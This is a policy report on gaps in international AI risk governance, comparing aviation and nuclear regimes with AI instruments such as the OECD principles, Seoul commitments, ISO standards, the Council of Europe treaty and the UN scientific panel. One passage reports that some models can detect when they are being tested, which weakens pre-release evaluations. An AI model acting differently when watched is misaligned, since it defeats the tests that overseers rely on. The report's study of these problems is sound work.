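# Missing international frameworks for AI risk and the pressure on countries that adopt AI early

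## What a mature risk framework does

International frameworks for AI risk are the rules, standards and procedures that several countries share for managing the harm AI can do. They exist only in part. Governments have agreed on principles, set up expert panels and collected voluntary reports from companies, and standards bodies have published a few technical documents. Governments agree much less on how to test an AI system, who besides its developer should check the results, or whom to tell when a system causes harm in another country. A country that builds, uses or regulates AI ahead of the others has to answer those questions itself and defend its answers to its own industry and its trading partners.

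Risk management follows much the same steps in every industry: work out what can go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe it would be, decide how much risk to accept, reduce the rest and keep watching for surprises. Deciding how much to accept is a political judgement that no calculation can settle. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of four industries by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, gives a British example. The Health and Safety Executive compiled the risks of death that people already accept from everyday activities such as driving, and used them as a benchmark for nuclear power stations.

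Four kinds of instrument put such decisions into practice, and one product can fall under all of them. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might be written in one country and sold in a dozen. A principle sets the aim that the program should not discriminate. Engineers and officials in a standards body agree on a technical standard, which specifies how to meet that aim, such as which error rates to measure for which groups of applicants. The standard is voluntary unless a law refers to it. A law makes the aim a duty for the seller or the employer and sets a penalty, but it usually applies in only one jurisdiction. A treaty binds states, which might promise to have such a law or to accept certificates issued by one another, an arrangement called mutual recognition. Principles, codes and company pledges are called soft law because no court can fine anyone for ignoring them.

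Each instrument is weak without the others. If a law requires a test for discrimination but no standard defines the test, every seller has to guess what it is. Sellers can choose whether to follow a standard unless a law requires it. And without mutual recognition, the seller of the hiring program may have to prove the same thing a dozen times.

### Six functions

A framework is mature when it performs six functions, whatever mix of instruments it uses.

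1. Shared terms and risk classes. Countries use the same words for the same systems and harms, and sort them by severity in the same way.
2. Agreed tests. Two laboratories in different countries, given the same system, would run the same procedure and could compare their results.
3. Verification by someone other than the developer. A regulator, an auditor or a foreign inspector sees the evidence at first hand.
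4. Incident notification across borders. A country that learns of an accident, or a near miss, tells the others that it could affect.
5. Consequences for non-compliance. Whoever breaks the rules loses a licence, a market or money, and knows beforehand what will trigger the loss.
6. A procedure for updating. The rules change on a known schedule or by a known vote, without a new treaty each time.

Behrens and Özcan draw a similar list from nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Their five items leave out cross-border notification, which is understandable because they used the list to grade the policies of single companies. More usefully, they describe how the parts connect. In a mature regime, a test for a fully defined condition produces a rating, and the rating triggers a defined action. For example, if the British nuclear regulator finds that a plant exceeds acceptable risk, it can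 withdraw the licence. The plant then stays shut until the operator has reduced the risk and the regulator has approved a new safety case, the operator's written argument that the plant is safe.

### Civil aviation

States signed the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of civil aviation, in 1944. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that grew out of it, dates from 1947 and now has 193 members. ICAO publishes its standards as annexes to the convention. Its council adopts amendments by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of members object. Any state that cannot comply has to notify ICAO of the difference. These notifications fulfill the sixth function by letting pilots and regulators look up which states deviate from which standards.

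National authorities set the tests. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers to keep the probability of a critical system failure below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. According to European and American certification guidance, past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of those accidents caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per hour for all systems together. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it. Dividing the limit among these gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each one.

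National authorities certify aircraft and audit airlines, and since 1999 ICAO has audited those authorities under a compulsory programme. After an accident, the state where it happened leads the investigation, and the states of the aircraft's registry, operator, designer and manufacturer may take part. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent future accidents, so it does not assign blame. The investigators must send the other states a preliminary report within thirty days.

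ICAO cannot ground or fine an airline, so any consequences come from its members. The convention obliges each state to recognise the others' airworthiness certificates only if they meet the minimum standards, and the European Union keeps a public list of airlines it bars from its airspace. A country with poor oversight therefore risks its airlines losing foreign routes.

A mature framework can still fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people. Behrens and Özcan note that investigations found Boeing had not shared critical information about the risks. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, so outside verification was largely nominal. The framework's other functions worked better. Indonesia and Ethiopia investigated with American participation, and within days of the second crash regulators around the world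 had grounded the aircraft, several of them before the FAA did.

### Nuclear safety

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957. Many of its safety standards are not legally binding, and national regulators set the numerical limits. According to Behrens and Özcan, American operators must show that the chance of core damage is below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or once in 10,000 years of running one reactor, and that the chance of a large release of radioactivity is below 10⁻⁶. France's limit for core damage is ten times lower, at 10⁻⁵. If the roughly 400 reactors operating worldwide were all exactly at the American limit, core damage would occur about once in 25 years; at the French limit, about once in 250. Britain relies less on numbers and requires each operator to prove that it has brought risk as low as is reasonably practicable, so the regulator judges plant by plant. A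 mature framework evidently lets countries disagree about how much risk is acceptable, provided that they measure the same thing.

The international duty to report nuclear accidents came late, in response to a single accident. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the outside world learned of it two days later, after monitors at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. That September, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature. It requires states that join to report immediately any accident whose radiation could matter to another country.

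In 1990, the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which gives officials and journalists a common vocabulary. Its levels run from 1 to 7, with each step roughly ten times more severe than the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. The scale's weakness is that the country where the event happens assigns the level. Japan first rated Fukushima at 4 in March 2011, then at 5, and did not raise it to 7 until a month after the tsunami.

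People who propose an "IAEA for AI" often have its inspectors in mind. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that favours a UN-centred framework, presents the agency's mix of inspection and technical assistance as a model in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). But the IAEA's compulsory inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The safety of power plants depends on national regulators, visits by IAEA teams at a government's invitation, and peer review under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, in which governments question one another's reports. Anyone who wants the IAEA's powers for AI should say which arrangement they mean, because states accepted compulsory inspections as part of a bargain over nuclear weapons.

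### What carries over to AI

Both regimes developed slowly. Aviation took 55 years to get from its founding treaty to compulsory audits. Nuclear power had an international agency for 29 years before it had a notification treaty, and for 37 before it had a convention on plant safety. New rules often followed disasters, and Behrens and Özcan find the same pattern elsewhere: modern drug regulation took shape after the thalidomide scandal, and American rules for federal dams came in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. AI governance is hardly late by these standards, since the OECD adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI only in 2019, but they may be the wrong standards for a technology whose leading products change within months.

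The comparison fails first because nobody has numbers for a general-purpose AI model like those behind aviation's one-in-a-billion limit. Each step in deriving that limit used a quantity that people could count or at least defend: accidents per hour, the share due to systems, and the number of ways a system can bring the aircraft down. An AI model's developers may discover abilities they did not design, and the harm often depends on what a user intends, for which there is no failure rate. The risks also cross the boundaries between regulators, since a single model may help with both chemistry and biology, which separate authorities oversee.

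Even basic counts of AI accidents are unreliable. The World Internet Conference reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, using data from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The monitor collects cases from news coverage, so some of the rise reflects greater press interest, but no one can say how much without a reporting duty that applies across countries.

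In the four older industries, the state defines acceptable risk and the company proves that it stays within it. Behrens and Özcan, surveying AI in October 2024, found that the companies set the limits and states asked for permission to inspect. The limits also differed between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers, both had a threshold for a model that could help someone with basic scientific training work towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic's policy was to halt development, while OpenAI's was to halt deployment and continue developing. Some governments have since legislated, but Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten their policies themselves.

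Countries also have less incentive to agree on rules for AI. A country can refuse to let a foreign airliner land, so airlines and their governments needed common rules to do business. A nuclear reactor stays where its operator built it, under one regulator. An AI model can serve users abroad from servers at home, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it, so the receiving country may have no obvious point at which to ask for a certificate.

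A mature framework for AI would not need a world regulator, because the division of labour used in aviation and nuclear safety does carry over to AI. ICAO and the safety side of the IAEA supply the common terms, the audits or reviews and the channel for notification, and leave penalties for companies to national regulators.

### Three ways of being early

A country can lead in building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), in deploying AI widely, or in legislating on it. Each kind of lead brings a different problem, and few countries lead in all three.

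The builders are mainly the United States and China. Most of the developers that signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024 were American. The rest included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The list is a poor guide to capability and understates China, whose DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. Builders lack agreed tests and outside verification. A builder's own officials are best placed to see inside its laboratories, and every other country has to take their word or the company's.

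A country can lead in building AI without leading in its use. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025*, the United States led the world in frontier models and computing infrastructure in late 2025 but ranked 24th in use. Microsoft publishes the most widely quoted comparison between countries, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The company adjusts anonymised usage data from its own products for device market share, internet access and population, as *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains. The table sets its figures for two earlier periods beside those for the second quarter of 2026, as reported in Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), in Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* and, for South Korea, in ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden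 hännille*.

| Country | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Latest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 1 |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 2 |
| Ireland | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% | 3 |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% | 4 |
| Norway | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% | 5 |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 12 |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 21 |
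| Germany | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% | 23 |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% | |

Australia also belongs with the wide deployers, at 39.5% and 11th place in the first quarter. China was outside the top 25 that quarter, but its ranking reflects the limits of the measure more than the country's actual adoption. ETN reports that the measure does not yet cover all new AI services, and that its next extension should raise China's figure in particular.

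These are shares of people, so someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as someone who uses it all day at work. Microsoft cautions that wide use does not by itself show higher productivity or growth, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). Wide use also shows little about risk, which depends more on where an institution puts the system. The Emirates stand out here too. The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026) reports that the government wants half of federal services to run with AI agents within two years. These systems plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. The government also plans to train 80,000 federal employees to work with them.

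A country that deploys AI widely often runs models built by a foreign company. It most needs incident notification, because the first sign of a fault may appear in another country's hospital or ministry. It also needs a framework that can impose consequences on developers outside its territory.

The European Union and China legislated early. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and China issued interim rules for generative AI services in 2023 and rules on labelling AI-generated content in 2025. South Korea's national AI law took effect in January 2026. In the United States, states have legislated where Congress has not. Singapore, which ranks second in the world in AI use, has relied on voluntary guidance. Without shared international terms or agreed tests, a country that legislates early has to decide for itself what counts as a risky system and as adequate testing, and foreign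 companies may then treat its definitions as a trade barrier.

South Korea comes closest to being early in all three ways. It has its own model developers, it recorded the largest rise in use of any country in the second quarter, and it has a national law in force.

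## The international instruments on AI risk and what each covers

Countries that are early in any of these ways can consult more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, according to a July 2026 count by a United Nations panel of scientists. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel found them fragmented, inconsistent, and rarely tested to see whether they work. Far fewer have backers on several continents, and those range from a treaty to promises that companies made at a summit.

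### Principles, pledges and company reports

The oldest instrument is the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies, adopted in May 2019. Its five principles are that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and the rule of law, be transparent enough for people to challenge its results, work safely throughout its life, and have someone accountable for it. OECD recommendations have no legal force, but the organisation expects governments that adhere to them to do their best to carry them out. After the last revision, in May 2024, the principles had 47 adherents, including the European Union. The G20, which includes China and India, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019.

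The most useful part of the OECD recommendation may be its definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI use nearly the same wording, so a program that ranks job applicants counts as AI under all three. But the OECD does not sort systems by severity, so each country decides whether the hiring program belongs in a stricter class and what follows if it does. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm, but it does not explain how to check that they can.

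The G7 governments addressed developers more directly. After their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, they negotiated an eleven-point code of conduct for organisations building the most advanced AI systems, which they published that October. In it, they ask developers to look for risks before and after release, publish what their models can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, a seven-part questionnaire on how organisations do these things. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a South Korean private school.

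The OECD publishes developers' answers, so a regulator in a country without its own testing laboratory can at least compare what they claim. But each organisation describes its tests in its own words, so two answers about the same danger may rest on measurements that nobody can compare. The OECD does not audit the answers, and a developer loses nothing by leaving one vague.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are more demanding as written. Each signatory promised to publish a framework that states which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would detect a model approaching them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its own thresholds. Sixteen companies signed at first and a few joined later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published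 or updated such a framework during 2025.

The signatories also judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. The governments that hosted the signing did not assign anyone to check. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, notes that a Chinese industry alliance had its members sign a separate safety commitment. Most American and Chinese developers have therefore made separate sets of promises, with no common threshold.

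Seoul was the second in a series of summits that began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Later summits broadened the subject. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. At New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration concerned mainly with access to AI, skills and economic development. More governments endorsed it than any other summit text, but it contains the weakest safety demands on developers. Developers separately promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use their products and to test their models in more languages. The next summit will take place in Geneva in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections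 on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

### Technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee in which national standards bodies vote. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is guidance, so companies cannot be certified against it. It explains where AI needs additions to ISO's general method for managing risk, for example because a system's behaviour can change as its data change.

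Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. To qualify, a company writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and selects controls from an annex to the standard. An outside auditor then reads the documents, interviews staff and checks whether the company does what it wrote down. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year, and the certifier can withdraw it.

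The auditor examines the company's management, which limits what the certificate proves about a product. The seller of the hiring program would have to show that it had considered whether the program disadvantages some groups of applicants and had recorded what it did about the problem. The standard would not specify which error rates to measure or how large a gap between groups is too large. Two sellers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one's program discriminates far more than the other's.

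With these certificates, unlike other AI instruments, an audit in one country can count in another, because the national accreditation bodies that approve the auditors have long-standing arrangements for recognising one another's work. ISO's member bodies review every standard at least once every five years, so revision does not depend on a summit. The EU has ordered separate European standards for its own AI law.

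### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. On 5 September 2024 it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council's members drafted the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan, Australia and Mexico.

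According to the Council of Europe's summary, the treaty's parties, the states and organisations it binds, must make sure that activities involving AI respect seven principles, including human dignity, equality and reliability. Someone affected by a decision that an AI system made or largely shaped must receive enough information to contest it and have an authority to complain to. People must know when they are dealing with a machine. Authorities must assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, repeat the assessment as circumstances change, and act on what they find. They may also ban particular uses.

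These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For the rest of the private sector, each party chooses between applying the treaty's own provisions and taking other measures that serve the same purpose. Three parties or signatories have declared different choices. The EU will rely on its AI Act, Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". A private employer that uses the hiring program could therefore face different duties in Oslo and in Kyiv under the same treaty.

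Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty excludes national defence altogether, and it excludes research and development unless testing a system could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, credits the treaty with flexible principles that are not tied to one technology, but expects its exemptions to limit its effect, above all the one for most private-sector activity. "Exemption" is a little strong, since a party that declines to apply the treaty's provisions to companies must still address the risks they create, but the criticism holds in practice because the party chooses how to address them. The research exclusion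 matters a great deal for frontier AI, because a developer may discover a dangerous ability during training, long before release.

The treaty is not yet in force. According to LexBlog, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU had ratified the treaty on 15 May, and in late October the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed no other ratification.

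The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of its 27 member states has signed separately. The three will have to come from the 15 members outside the EU that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, or from a member that has yet to sign. If all four missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027. Among this report's other cases, the United States has signed, while Australia, China, Singapore and South Korea have not.

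A signature has some legal weight in the meantime, because under the general law of treaties a state that has signed must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian account of the delay, cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", a binding treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting it without having to change their rules. Its Conference of the Parties, which would review how states apply the treaty, cannot begin work until the treaty takes effect. Even then, Portfolio points out, it will not be a court or have the power to impose sanctions. It would more closely resemble the peer review of the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

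### Expert panels and the UN Dialogue

Two groups of experts now report regularly on the evidence. The first grew out of the Bletchley summit and produces the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts worked on the second full edition, published in February 2026, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. The report focuses on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks follow and how well the known safeguards work, and it makes no policy recommendations. It finds that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, partly because some models can detect when they are being tested. This bears directly on the second function of a mature framework, because governments that agreed on a common test would still have to question what its results mean.

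The second group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a wider mandate and a firmer place in the UN system. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (UN, 2026). Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, are co-chairs. Members serve for three years, independently of any government or company.

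The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to the economy, human rights and child safety, and warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters summary in The Standard. The means of building such models are even more concentrated. The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

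Some critics doubt that the panel can keep to its "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that questions such as how states should attract investment or build computing capacity are inherently political. He also sees a contradiction in the panel's report, which deplores the concentration of AI in a few companies but recommends spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, which depends on those same companies. His objections apply more to the panel's advice about development than to its account of risk. The narrower problem for risk management is that the panel's task is to review existing research, so it can report what developers and outside scientists have published but cannot demand access to a model.

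Governments discussed the preliminary report at the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes the Dialogue as the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN member states took part. The organisers counted 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, so it seems that all member states were invited but not all attended. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that officials presented the Dialogue as a complement to other initiatives and that its mandate excludes military AI.

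The session's two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, produced a summary, which does not commit any government to anything. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the recurring themes were unequal access to AI, the protection of human rights and children, and the capacity of developing countries to shape and govern the technology. These are the concerns of countries that mostly receive AI from elsewhere. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, after the panel's first full report. The text that sets these two sessions, reproduced in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), mentions no later one.

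### The instruments against the six functions

The table shows which functions of a mature framework each instrument covers. "In part" means the instrument covers some of the function. "On paper" means the treaty text provides for the function but the treaty is not in force.

| Instrument | Legal force | Shared terms | Agreed tests | Outside verification | Incident notification | Consequences | Updating |
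|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | None | In part | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | None | In part | No | No | No | No | In part |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Voluntary standards | In part | No | In part | No | In part | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding once in force | On paper | No | On paper | No | On paper | On paper |
| Seoul commitments | None | No | No | No | No | No | No |
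| New Delhi declaration | None | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | None | In part | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | None | In part | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| UN Global Dialogue | None | No | No | No | No | No | No |

None of these instruments provides agreed tests (the second function) or cross-border incident notification (the fourth). Outside them, safety institutes from several countries have run joint tests, and the OECD has proposed a common format for incident reports, but no government has to use either. On verification, an ISO auditor can inspect a company's procedures, but no instrument gives outsiders the right to examine a model. The only penalty in the table that anyone can impose today is withdrawal of an ISO certificate, which hurts a company only if its customers or regulator require the certificate.

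The instruments cover shared terms and updating better than the other functions. These are also the easiest to perform, because adopting a definition or reading an annual report does not require a company to open its laboratory or a government to admit an accident. The treaty could change the entries for verification and consequences, mostly through national authorities and complaints procedures, but it would not fill the two empty columns.

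In November 2026 the European Parliament called for an international agreement on technologies with consequences for global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports the vote as 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution is not binding, and inspections on the nuclear model would have to be negotiated separately. China is instead pursuing a new World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

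### How ready 24 countries are

A government can notify other countries only of the incidents it hears about, so international notification depends on domestic arrangements. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led an assessment of these arrangements for the World Internet Conference, published in November 2026. The sample includes 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones. Among them are Australia, China, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, as well as France, Germany and Italy from the EU.

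The researchers rated each country on 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. The indicators are based on 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a law obliges companies to report AI incidents. The researchers looked for laws, institutions and standards that existed on 31 August 2026, and for actions such as investigations or emergency exercises since January 2024. They then rated each indicator S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. A country rated S or A on an indicator has what the assessment calls "relatively stable arrangements". About two in five of the 528 ratings were S or A.

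The table shows the share of S and A ratings in each dimension and the indicators on which the most and the fewest countries received these ratings.

| Dimension | Ratings in S or A | Most widespread | Least widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24) | Resources and capacity to implement (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
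| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international mechanisms (14) | Cross-border notification and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Deployment controls (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem | 27% | Managing AI agents' permissions (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

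Sixteen countries have stable arrangements for setting standards, which can include taking part in ISO's AI committee. Only five have them for deployment control, meaning rules and practices that let an authority or a developer approve, restrict or withdraw a system. Fourteen countries take part in international mechanisms, but only seven have arrangements for telling one another about AI risks. Only six have stable arrangements for incident reporting, so most governments in the sample would need a way to learn about accidents at home before they could report much under a notification treaty.

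The notification rating also covers more than a duty to notify. It is based partly on membership in networks of computer emergency teams, joint safety guidance and multinational exercises that include AI, so a country can rate well without having promised to warn anyone about a dangerous model.

A country can reach Tier A on laws and policies with just one item from a list of rules and one regulatory action on a particular product. A bill the government has submitted to parliament counts as a rule, and an investigation counts as an action, so a country with one pending bill and one open investigation is rated as having "relatively stable arrangements" for AI law. Only Tier S requires a general AI law in force, binding duties for general-purpose models and a decision against a product, along with several other conditions. A country that relies on voluntary guidance alone cannot rise above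 Tier C. The researchers also credited EU regulations to each of the three EU countries, so one law may raise the ratings of all three.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh used only public information. They recorded "No" when they found no evidence in their listed sources, so a "No" could mean either that an arrangement does not exist or that a government keeps it confidential. Secrecy seems most likely in incident handling and emergency planning, so the low figures there may understate what governments can do. They give no country an overall score and warn against reading the assessment as a ranking or applying its findings to countries outside the sample.

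The Beijing-based sponsor also has an interest in the result, because a finding that countries coordinate poorly supports the international mechanisms that the publication recommends. Chinese institutions supplied the writing group, but one of the two leaders works at Cambridge, and the contributors include the British Standards Institution and the French organisation SaferAI. The appendix contains the tests for every tier, so readers can check a country's ratings against its laws.

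## Why international rules fall behind the technology

Countries have been slow to agree on common tests for AI and on a duty to warn each other of accidents, mostly for five reasons. Treaties and standards take years to write. Scientists do not agree on how to measure dangerous abilities, and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. The states whose agreement matters most are rivals, and in some forums a single member can block a decision.

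### The time that treaties and standards take

The ISO/IEC (2026) rules, in force since 5 October 2026, give a standards committee 36 months from a project's acceptance to bring the text to its final vote. The committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months, and a project that misses the limit lapses automatically. ISO (2026) told its committees that this single limit would be stricter than the 18-, 24- and 36-month tracks it replaced, but the older tracks in ISO's planning chart ran to publication, while the new limit ends at the final vote.

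The 36 months also exclude the steps before a project starts and after drafting ends. A committee may first spend up to 24 months on a preliminary study, and the vote on whether to start a project normally lasts 12 weeks. Once the final draft is ready, ISO and IEC have up to 12 weeks to send it out for a vote, six weeks to hold the vote and six more to publish. A project that skipped the preliminary study but used the rest of its time would take about 44 months from proposal to publication. With the study and the extension, it would take about 80 months, or nearly seven years. Committees that agree early can finish sooner. European standards bodies, which work to their own timetable, are already late with the standards for the EU's AI Act.

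ISO's 36-month limit for developing a standard does not include the time laboratories spend running a draft test to compare their results. An agreed test for AI models is the kind of standard most likely to need such trials, so its committee could take far longer than that without breaking ISO's rules.

Treaties have no deadline. The Council of Europe began studying a possible treaty on AI in 2019, and the resulting treaty is still not in force. States can move much faster, as they did when the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents took effect six months after the Chernobyl explosion. Governments had just watched fallout cross their borders, and the convention required little of them unless an accident happened, when they had to send a warning. A treaty that made governments inspect AI laboratories would place a much heavier burden on them.

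### The gap in numbers

The usual measure of how fast AI is improving is the 50% time horizon from METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models. It is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* both put the recent doubling time at about four months.

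If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over *T* months. The table applies this to ISO's timetable.

| Time to the final vote | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 9 doublings, × 512 | 5.1 doublings, × 35 |
| 48 months, with the extension | 12 doublings, × 4,096 | 6.9 doublings, × 116 |
| 60 months, with a preliminary study but no extension | 15 doublings, × 32,768 | 8.6 doublings, × 380 |

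Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours when the committee starts. After 36 months at the slower pace, the best model would have a horizon of about 565 hours, or more than three months of full-time human work. At the faster pace, the horizon would be 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

### What METR's measurements can support

Nobody could check either of those figures today, because METR's tasks are too short. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer and none takes more than 30. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to tasks of a working month and a working year, leaving out models above that limit when fitting the line. It presents the resulting dates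 as conditional on the trend continuing, and it cautions that a horizon is not the time an AI can work unattended.

The measure also has weaknesses inside its range. For 29% of the tasks the human time is an expert's figure, because METR could not get valid timings from engineers, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain. METR's method also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. If *p* is the chance that an AI completes a task that takes a person time *t*, the fitted curve is

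log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α represents the AI's ability and β how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If β stays the same, every doubling requires the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend to fit the data and found that it is nearly flat for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, which AI systems find almost equally hard. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nine doublings are not nine equal steps, and a horizon 512 times longer does not make a model 512 times more dangerous.

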